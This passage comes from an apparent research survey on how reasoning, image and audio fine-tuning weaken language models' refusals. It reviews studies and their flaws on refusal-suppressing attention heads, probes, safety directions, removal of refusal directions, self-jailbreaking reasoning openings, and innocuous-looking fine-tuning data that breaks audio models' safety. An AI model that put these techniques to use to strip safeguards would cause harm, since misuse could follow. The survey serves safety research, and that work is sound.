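| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 10.5% | 15.3% |

Reasoning raised the rate in every comparison, and again on a third set of 52 requests. The effect was largest in Qwen3-32B. However, Li and colleagues found that reasoning did not make GLM-4.5-Air less safe.

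Yan and colleagues traced part of the difference in Qwen3-4B to its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. With reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty pair of reasoning tags. As the model begins its reply, some heads that would otherwise attend mostly to the word "assistant" attend to the empty space between the tags. Disabling these heads reduced the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. Yan and colleagues measured this signal in the activations and did not count refusals, so it is unclear how many refusals depend on these heads.

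Fine-tuning on GSM8K left this pattern almost unchanged, so the heads can't explain why a model becomes less safe after training on mathematics. They may still help explain why it is less safe when it reasons.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found heads that instead suppress refusal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on a model's activations, to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, including DeepSeek's distilled students, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the few tokens that mark its end. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance in the poorly aligned models to below 10%.

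The high scores during the reasoning are hard to interpret because the probe may have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. Its training data consisted of refusals of AdvBench prompts and ordinary answers to harmless chat, so refusal always coincided with a harmful request. If the probe detects harm, the high scores show that the model still recognised the request as harmful, but not that it was about to refuse. Disabling the heads provides stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers.

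The point at which a model decides whether to refuse may also vary. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers to the same prompt often varied between refusal and compliance, but answers that followed the same chain varied much less. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

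They then selected prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning chain, and regenerated the rest of the chain from successive sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome settled gradually, while in the distilled Llama-8B model the first sentence often decided it. After the opening "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the Llama model nearly always complied, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98 out of 1. After "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused all 15 times. These openings had similar effects in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B model, which suggests that both distilled models learned the pattern from their teacher model.

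In the first opening, the model treats the request as its own problem to solve, as it would a mathematics question. This could be another way for it to reach a harmful answer without an excuse. However, the wording doesn't reliably predict whether the model will answer, since a third opening that also began "I'm trying to figure out" usually led the Llama model to refuse.

### Neurons that serve both reasoning and safety

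To explain how training on mathematics changes a model, Yan and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the units that produce the model's activations. They added an openly malicious sentence to each HEx-PHI request, such as one stating a plan to use the answer for a crime. Qwen3-4B's harmful compliance then fell from 22.9% to 5%. They labelled the neurons whose activations rose most with the added sentence as safety-critical.

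Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful compliance by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Zeroing these neurons also lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for the random neurons. If reasoning and refusal depend on some of the same neurons, training that adjusts them for mathematics could also weaken refusal.

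The neurons may instead respond to explicit malice, since the altered requests contained more of it as well as drawing more refusals. Or they may be important for many tasks, in which case removing them would harm almost any ability.

Yan and colleagues went on to measure how these neurons changed during training. Let *a* be the average amount by which their activations shrank on harmful requests and *b* the average amount by which activations grew on mathematics. Their measure, reciprocal activation shift, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high:

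$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This measure correlated at 0.89 with the change in harmful compliance across eight checkpoints from Qwen3-4B's training on GSM8K. The correlation averaged 0.65 across four models and was lowest in Phi-3.5-mini, at 0.30. For random neurons, the correlation averaged 0.06 but was 0.68 in OLMo-2-1B. Eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The zeroing experiment is therefore better evidence of a shared role.

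In ordinary chat models, removing a single refusal direction from the activations reliably stops the model from refusing and does little other damage. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, this removal worked less reliably and typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from the rest of what they do.

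### Measuring the shift along a safety direction

Even if reasoning and refusal use the same neurons, they could correspond to different directions across those neurons. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured how far these directions conflict. They used LoRA to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 300 HEx-PHI requests, and a score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as harmful. After training, the share of answers counted as harmful rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

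To find the safety direction, they paired each of the 520 AdvBench prompts with a standard refusal and with a compliant reply. They ran both versions through the original model and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token. At each layer the safety direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{i=1}^{520}\left(h_i^{\text{refuse}} - h_i^{\text{comply}}\right), \qquad \hat S = \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

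The reasoning direction $\hat R$ comes from the same kind of subtraction applied to correct and incorrect solutions to problems from four sources, including mathematics competitions and graduate-level science questions.

They then compared the two directions using a whitened cosine. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. Whitening corrects for this with the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ:

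$$\cos_w(\hat R,\hat S) = \frac{\hat R^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat S}{\sqrt{(\hat R^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat R)(\hat S^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat S)}}$$

The result was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. Movement towards better reasoning would therefore also be movement away from refusal. But the conflict was weak. Zhu and colleagues concentrated on the layers where training had changed the activations for harmful requests more than those for harmless ones, and there the cosine averaged about 0.13 in size. That corresponds to an angle of about 97 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation at all. (The conflict was much stronger in the last three layers of the 7B model, at around −0.7.)

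The reasoning direction may also partly reflect the difference between human writing and the model's writing. The correct solutions were reference answers, such as official competition solutions, while the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts.

The training also did not clearly improve reasoning. On the science questions, the 3B model's score fell from 29.7% to 28.6% and the 7B model's rose from 33.3% to 35.7%. Most changes on competition mathematics were within the variation between runs. The loss of safety is therefore hard to attribute to better reasoning.

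A more direct measure is displacement, the distance that training moved the activations along the safety direction:

$$d = (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})\cdot \hat S$$

A negative value means movement towards compliance. In the 7B model, all the selected layers moved towards compliance, with an average of −7.08. In the 3B model, some moved towards compliance and others towards refusal, with an average close to zero (−0.013), and the next five layers all moved towards refusal. Yet harmful compliance roughly doubled in both models, so simple movement along the safety direction can't explain the increase in the 3B model.

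Across individual prompts, displacement had a correlation of 0.475 with the change in harmfulness score in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as showing that prompts that shifted further away from safety also lost more safety. But they define movement away from safety as negative and a rise in harmfulness as positive, so that relation should give a negative correlation. They do not make clear how they handled the signs. The correlations also cover only the third of prompts whose scores changed.

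Penalising displacement during training returned harmful compliance to about its original level in both models, which suggests that the direction matters. But Zhu and colleagues had no equivalent of the copying control, so training on data without reasoning might have moved the activations just as far.

### What the two probes show

Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes on each model before and after fine-tuning. Both probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

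The harm probe distinguished the 300 HEx-PHI requests from 300 ordinary ones in Alpaca with an accuracy of about 0.98 in both models, before and after training. The decision probe used only the HEx-PHI requests and predicted whether the model would refuse or answer. After training, it did no better in any layer than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it.

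Before training, the decision probe did little better than always predicting a refusal, so it had little accuracy to lose. The 3B model refused about 91% of the requests, so that prediction would be right about 91% of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, by 92.3% to 91.7%, or about two more correct predictions in 300. The paper's introduction describes the refusal rate as falling to the level of random chance, but the trained models still refused about 80% and 75% of the requests.

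The fall means that a simple classifier could no longer predict the model's decision from the end of the prompt, but the model may still have linked harm to refusal and made its decision later. Before training, these models never wrote out their reasoning between thinking tags. Afterwards, the 3B model did so for 46% of the HEx-PHI requests and the 7B model for 60%. If a model decides during its reasoning, as the models studied by Yamaguchi and colleagues often did, a classifier applied only to the prompt will miss the decision.

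Results from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model support this interpretation. After similar training, it reasoned in this way on only 1 of the 300 requests, and the decision probe's peak accuracy rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.97.

The harm probe could be separating requests by topic alone, because HEx-PHI requests are about subjects such as malware and fraud, while most Alpaca requests are about everyday matters. A harder test would include harmless requests about dangerous subjects. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B became worse at distinguishing harmful inputs after training on GSM8K. They used a simpler kind of probe, a different model and a different training set, any of which could explain the disagreement. Still, models' recognition of harm may not survive every kind of reasoning training.

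The answers themselves give some support to the idea of a failed decision. In Zhu and colleagues' trained models, 67% of the harmful answers that followed explicit reasoning had mentioned safety or ethics in that reasoning. Nearly all the harm was in such answers:

| Model after training | Harmful when it reasoned first | Harmful when it answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7% | 1.9% |
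| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 4.2% |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of reasoning, because the models were not randomly assigned to reason or answer directly. The original 3B model gave harmful answers to 10.0% of all requests, while the trained model's direct answers were harmful 1.9% of the time. This suggests that the trained model answered directly mainly when it would have refused anyway. The comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off doesn't have this problem, and it showed a smaller effect.

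### Models in which the effect did not appear

Zhu and colleagues count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety gets worse while scores on reasoning tests hold steady or improve. Only the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models met this criterion. The table shows the other cases.

| Model and training data | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
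| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 7.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 7.0% | 4.7% | Mixed |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | 5.0% | Worse on mathematics |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0% | 30.7% | Much worse |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0% | 12.7% | Slightly worse |

The first four cases used the same collection of worked solutions as the main experiment, but with different training settings. The fifth used MetaMathQA, another set of mathematics solutions, which has no tags around the reasoning. None of the five runs clearly increased harmful compliance, so the criterion did not exclude any case where safety had plainly collapsed.

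The training seems to have gone badly for Gemma and Ministral. Ministral's accuracy on the science questions fell from 41.5% to 19.0%, and a model that has lost so much ability may also be worse at giving a usable harmful answer. These two cases are therefore weak evidence of what successful reasoning training would have done.

Whether training makes a model reason before it answers may matter more than the model's size. The 14B model of Zhu and colleagues seemed to resist the effect, but Yong and Bach found harmful compliance of at least 60% in an s1.1 model built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The most obvious difference is that the model of Zhu and colleagues never adopted the new style of reasoning, and did not begin its responses with thinking tags even on mathematics problems.

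### Why the reported losses differ so much

The reported rises in harmful compliance range from a few percentage points to more than 75. Two of the models in the table below started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model.

| Study | Starting model | Training data | Test and cut-off | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 science and puzzle solutions | StrongREJECT, 2 or more | From under 5% to 80.2% |
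| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 mathematics, code and general solutions | HEx-PHI, 3 or more | From 13.3% to 25.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | Eight chat models | GSM8K | HEx-PHI, 3 or more | Up 5.3 points on average |

Part of the gap between 80.2% and 25.3% comes from how often the models reasoned. Yong and Bach had their models reason for a fixed amount before every answer, while Zhu and colleagues' 7B model reasoned on only 60% of the requests. When it did reason, it gave harmful answers 39.2% of the time. If it had reasoned on every request and that rate had held, its harmful compliance would have risen from 25.3% to about 39%, which is still only half of Yong and Bach's 80.2%.

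The difference in cut-offs probably explains only part of the remaining gap between the two studies. A vague answer that scores 2 would count as harmful in one study and not in the other. But in the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach examined closely, about 90% of the answers scored 3, so most would have counted as harmful under either rule.

The requests differ too. HEx-PHI includes categories such as political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which an ordinary chat model may well answer. That probably explains why the original Qwen model had a higher rate on HEx-PHI than on StrongREJECT, despite the stricter cut-off. The two studies also used different training data and settings, and neither tested the other's model, so their results don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the remaining gap.

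The small average in Yan and colleagues' study is less surprising. Most of the eight models were not reasoning models, and GSM8K solutions are only a few lines of arithmetic, so training on them gave a model little practice in the long, exploratory reasoning in which Yong and Bach found the excuses.

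## Training a language model to read images

Developers build a vision-language model by joining an image encoder to a language model, and they usually change the language model's weights in the process. The resulting model may answer harmful requests that the original language model refused, even when the requests contain no image. The best-documented safety losses are in models from 2023 and 2024. Current models refuse most harmful text requests, but recent studies rarely compare them with the language models they were built from.

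### How the parts are joined

Developers usually start with a chat model and an existing image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*). The language model reads the converted patches alongside the question, as if they were extra tokens.

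LLaVA, a widely copied open model, learns in two stages. In the alignment stage, developers train only the projector, using pictures with captions. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they train the projector and the language model together on questions about pictures. The encoder stays fixed throughout. Both stages use the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p\big(y_t \mid P(E(\text{image})),\, x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

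Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, x is the text of the question and y is the target answer.

A request with no image never passes through the encoder or the projector, so any change in how the model answers it must come from visual instruction tuning, not the alignment stage. Some early designs kept the language model frozen to retain its language skills. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) write in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that those designs struggled on visual tasks, so developers began to update the language model too. According to Ye and colleagues, safety suffers more when a larger share of the weights changes.

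### Losses on text-only requests

Lee and colleagues adapted the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat with LLaVA's data and recipe. They first removed every example with text that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe or a picture that an explicit-image detector flagged. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful text requests, using Llama Guard 3 to judge its responses.

| Test | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
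|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Combined | 10.4% | 54.4% |

The model hadn't simply deteriorated. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other languages was 51.4% both before and after.

WildJailbreak accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the weight in the combined figure, and many of its prompts disguise the harmful request with a jailbreak. The rise from 10.4% to 54.4% therefore mostly reflects weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Harmful compliance also rose substantially, by about 20 points, on the plainer requests in SORRY-Bench.

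*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in models that other developers had built. The study compared LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the chat models they were built on. Each model received 40 questions about prohibited activities, alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. Their agreement on a sample of 100 was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect).

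All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. With a jailbreak, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of its language model, Vicuna. Without a jailbreak, it was only 6 points higher, a difference of two or three questions out of 40, which could be chance.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new weights, because the vision-language models always received an image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used a blank white picture to imitate a text-only request, but even a blank picture can change how often a model refuses. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by testing with text alone.

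Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that the models forget how to respond to adversarial prompts because visual instruction tuning doesn't train them to refuse. To their knowledge, no one deliberately included refusals in LLaVA's training data.

### Looser threshold or poorer separation

After adaptation, Llama-2-Chat's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%, which suggests that the model had become less likely to refuse in general.

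Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B and got a different result. The table shows their figures alongside rough values of separation (d′) and threshold (c), calculated by counting every answer to a harmful request as a refusal unless Llama Guard flagged it.

| Language model | Harmful compliance | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, before | 10.4% | 68.0% | 0.79 | −0.86 |
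| Llama-2-Chat, after | 54.4% | 19.6% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna, before | 11.6% | 27.3% | 1.80 | −0.30 |
| Vicuna, after | 58.7% | 25.3% | 0.45 | 0.44 |

By this calculation, Llama-2-Chat's threshold loosened a great deal, but its separation barely changed. Vicuna's threshold also loosened, and Vicuna lost most of its separation because it answered far more harmful requests while refusing harmless ones about as often as before.

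The model's greater willingness to comply is more certain than the change in how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report slightly different results for what seems to be the same training of Llama-2-Chat. There, the model complied with 58.6% of harmful prompts and refused 25.1% of harmless ones, which would put d′ at 0.45, a clear fall. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different tests. Most of the harmful ones were in the jailbreak-heavy set and the harmless ones were plain, so a model that had become easier to trick would show a lower d′ even if it still recognised undisguised harm.

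It is fairer to compare XSTest's safe prompts with its own unsafe ones. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, ran both sets on LLaVA-1.5 7B, which was built with the same recipe and language model as the adapted Vicuna. LLaVA refused 75.5% of the unsafe prompts and 8.0% of the safe ones, a d′ of about 2.1, so it could evidently still tell plain harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Without the same test on the original Vicuna, though, there is no way to know how much better it was at this before image training.

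Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to training data in which nearly every question gets a full answer. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA models on 5,000 ordinary examples and VLGuard, a set of 2,000 image examples that includes refusals of harmful requests. Replacing the harmful pictures in VLGuard with random ones made little difference in most cases. Cutting each refusal to one sentence also made little difference.

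The proportion of refusals mattered much more. Without the ordinary examples, refusals made up about two-thirds of the data, and LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on it refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but also 48% of the safe ones. The higher share of refusals mainly lowered the model's threshold for refusing, c, which fell from 0.36 in the original LLaVA to −1.14. Its ability to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, d′, rose only from 2.1 to 2.4.

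Wang and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmless questions about medical images. The models then refused substantially more harmful requests with images, and the researchers conclude that the earlier training had obscured the models' safety rather than erased it. But their judge searched for refusal phrases, and a model trained to refuse arbitrary questions may refuse more requests of every kind. The increase could therefore reflect a lower threshold for refusing, and it doesn't prove that the models still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

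### Changes inside the network

Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to Llama-2-Chat before and after it was adapted to read images, and measured the cosine similarity of the two models' activations at each layer. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and fell to about 0.2 in the deepest. It was about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests.

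This comparison alone can't show which layers caused the loss. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a change in an early layer affects all the later ones. And if one model is about to refuse while the other is about to answer, their late activations will differ whatever the cause.

Freezing layers during visual instruction tuning is a better test. Lee and colleagues held different groups of layers fixed and trained the rest.

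| Layers held fixed | Harmful compliance, text only | Harmless refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 improved safety. It reduced harmful compliance by 17 points, to 41.3%, while barely increasing over-refusal and without lowering visual accuracy. The benefit can't come simply from training fewer weights, because freezing the 17 upper layers left even fewer to train and did not improve safety. Still, 41.3% is about four times the original model's rate, so most of the safety loss occurred even with layers 6 to 14 frozen. The same method reduced Vicuna's harmful compliance from 58.7% to 47.6%.

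Freezing may also fail against harsher training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested six text models attacked by training on a hundred harmful examples. Freezing every layer up to the depth where refusal seemed to arise did not preserve refusals in any of them.

### Four repairs and their costs

Lee and colleagues also tried to restore refusals by training on more data or by combining models. Their "mixed" training added VLGuard to the visual instruction data, and their "sequential" training used VLGuard alone after the visual instruction training.

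The preference-training experiments used Tulu-2 instead of Llama-2-Chat, because Llama-2-Chat had already had preference training. Tulu-2 has the same design but had learned only from example answers. The training data were either text-only preferences about safety or preferences about answers to questions with images.

The last repair was weight merging. They combined the sequentially trained model with a copy of the adapted model that had received extra visual chat training instead:

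$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

where θ stands for a model's weights. The best results for Llama came with α at 0.4, a mixture of 40% safe model and 60% chat model.

| Language model and repair | Harmful, text only | Harmful, with images | Harmless refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
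| Llama-2-Chat, mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat, sequential | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | not given | 61.6% |
| Tulu-2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Tulu-2, text preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Tulu-2, image preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |
| Vicuna, none | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna, sequential | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
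| Vicuna, merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Mixed training nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images, with almost no downside, but did little to reduce harmful answers to text-only requests. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that visual training and safety training have conflicting effects on the model. A simpler explanation is that every example in VLGuard has an image, so the model may have learned to refuse only when it sees one. Training on text-only preferences reduced harmful answers to text-only requests but hardly affected answers to requests with images.

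Sequential training fixed the unsafe responses to both kinds of request by making the model refuse almost anything suspicious. Llama-2-Chat again refused about as many harmless questions as it had before it was trained to read images, and Vicuna refused nearly all of them.

The damage to Llama's vision is less serious than the drop in its average score suggests. Its scores on two of the three visual tests fell by only 3 to 5 points. On the third, MME, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model that scores 2% must have stopped answering in the expected form. It may have been refusing, or writing sentences that the exact-match scoring rejected.

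Merging had the best overall balance. Merged Vicuna answered fewer harmful text requests than the original language model (0.8% against 11.6%) and refused only slightly more harmless ones (31.1% against 27.3%). But it lost about 12 points of visual accuracy, while merged Llama lost about 3. Two other merging methods worked almost as well for Llama, so the exact formula doesn't seem critical. Lee and colleagues chose α using the same tests they report results on, which probably makes merging look a little better than it would on new tests.

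### Do current models still lose refusals?

Recent studies mostly compare a vision-language model's answers to text with its answers to images, without testing the language model it was built from. They can show whether current models refuse harmful text, but not how much the adaptation reduced refusals.

In a test of ten vision-language models, most refused harmful requests well when no image was included. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave the models 472 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They also asked unrelated everyday questions. The table shows the results without any image.

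| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 1.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 3.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 0.9% |

The first six models are adapted, meaning that their developers joined an encoder to an existing language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues class the last four as natively multimodal. If adaptation still did great damage, the first group should refuse harmful requests much less often than the second, but the two groups' refusal rates overlap and the lowest rate is in the second group. This is only indirect evidence, because the developers also differ in how much safety training they do. The low refusal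 rates for harmless questions don't rule out over-refusal, because everyday questions are much easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's.

Older models do worse on the same kind of test. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused about 42% and 30% of unsafe text requests, while Qwen2.5-VL and a Llama vision model refused about 80%. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that LLaVA and VILA models were poor at refusing such requests on several datasets.

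One likely reason for the difference is that developers now do more training after they add vision. The LLaVA recipe ends with visual instruction tuning, while Qwen3-VL also goes through reinforcement learning, including a stage for human preferences, as *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Such a stage could restore refusals that the visual training had weakened. If so, adding vision may still do damage that the finished model no longer shows.

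Reasoning training can make vision-language models less safe again. *SafeMLRM* (2025) found that jailbreak rates were 37% higher in models that had received this training than in the models they started from. *Think in Safety* (2025) also found reasoning models less safe, though most became safer when the requests were converted to text. The Thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, however, refused harmful text almost as often as the ordinary version.

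### A test with audio

Models that understand speech have much the same structure, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three finished audio models on harmless spoken questions. They kept the encoders fixed and used LoRA to adapt only the language models. The main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 factual questions recorded in 11 English accents. To test the models, they converted the 520 AdvBench prompts to speech and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

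Some runs used training questions chosen at random. Others used questions whose embeddings were closest to those of harmful prompts. An embedding here is a numerical summary of what a recording says or how it sounds. The questions chosen this way look innocent. For example, one of the closest matches to a request for hacking instructions is a question about when the polio vaccine was developed.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After random questions | Highest after closest questions |
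|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9% to 32.7% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% to 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% to 12.3% | 37.7% |

The random runs are the better guide to ordinary fine-tuning, and they show moderate losses in most cases. The 87.1% rate is a worst case, and it fell to 1.0% when Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same recordings before training.

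Models sometimes kept refusing harmful requests after training on other data. After training on multiple-choice questions from the MMSU dataset, harmful compliance was at most 7.3% in Audio Flamingo and 1.5% in Qwen, but 71.2% in Kimi-Audio. After training on examples with worked reasoning, Audio Flamingo and Qwen stayed within about one percentage point of their original rates. Roh and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gave these models a chance to detect harm and correct their answers. Yong and Bach saw the opposite in text models.

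They attribute the differences between models mainly to how each one passes audio to its language model, but the training settings also differed. Kimi-Audio was trained with ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo and for five passes through the data instead of three. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, higher learning rates generally made safety losses worse.

Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo on the same quarter of the questions twice, once as recordings and once as written transcripts. The recordings raised its harmful compliance from 7.7% to 20.2%, while the transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. In Qwen, the transcripts weakened safety more than the recordings did (16.4% harmful compliance against 9.4%). The form of the input can therefore matter as much as its content, but which form does more harm depends on the model.

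The refusal signal in Audio Flamingo's late layers largely disappeared after audio training. At layer 26, the average projection of the activations onto the refusal direction fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the questions, and to 8 after training on three-quarters. Training on transcripts preserved much more of the signal. The same measurement for Qwen is weak, because the researchers calculated the refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered prompts, and the original Qwen had answered only one of the 520 prompts.

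Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harm but have stopped refusing, much like the reasoning models discussed above. They base this partly on the fact that the encoders are frozen, so the language model receives the same information about each recording as before. This doesn't show that the language model still recognises the information as harmful.

Roh and colleagues' stronger evidence is that refusals were easy to restore. They took one badly damaged version of each model and added a system prompt telling it to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell from 24–66% to 0–0.6%. The models could evidently still refuse, and probably still recognised what to refuse. But a prompt like this can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the drop could partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse in general. A probe for harm in the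 language model's own layers would test recognition more directly, but they measured only the refusal signal there.

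## What an attached image does to refusal

Visual instruction tuning changes a model's weights, which also changes its answers to plain text. After tuning, attaching an image to a request, even a blank white one, can change how often the model refuses, although its weights stay the same. Researchers first described this effect as a loss of safety because they tested early models only on harmful requests. Newer tests that include harmless requests show that an image makes some models refuse less and others refuse more.

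### The representation gap

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. They used 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer. They also sent each request in four other ways: alone, with a caption in place of the picture, with a blank picture, and with a noisy picture. Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers.

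The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of requests sent alone and 5.5% of those sent with a caption. The rate rose to 56.9% with a blank picture and 61.5% with the original picture. Most of the increase therefore came from the presence of a picture rather than its content.

Liu and colleagues then compared the activations at the last token of each input. In a two-dimensional plot, text-only inputs formed one cluster and inputs with any image formed another. The researchers call the distance between these clusters the representation gap. The language model learned to refuse from text inputs, and adding an image moves its activations away from the region where it learned to do so. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that in LLaVA models the gap appears during vision-language pre-training and persists through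 fine-tuning, and proposes narrowing it during pre-training.

The best way to test whether the gap causes unsafe answers is to undo the shift and see whether the refusals return. Separate clusters don't prove it, because an image would change the model's representations even if it had no effect on safety.

### Subtracting the shift with CMRM

Liu and colleagues' method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), does this while the model is running, without any training. It processes the request once as text alone and once with a meaningless picture, and records the activations *h* at the last token in every layer. The difference between the two is an estimate of what the mere presence of a picture does. CMRM then removes this difference from the activations for the real picture:

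$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} - \alpha\,(h_{\text{blank}} - h_{\text{text}})$$

The strength α is usually 1. The correction should preserve whatever the real picture adds beyond a blank one. The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, which would push the activations further from the text-only ones and is probably a mistake. One version of CMRM calculates the shift separately for each request. Another version, which needs less computation, finds the main direction of the shift across a set of examples and uses it for every request.

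| Model and test | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, with picture | CMRM, one shift for all | CMRM, shift per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
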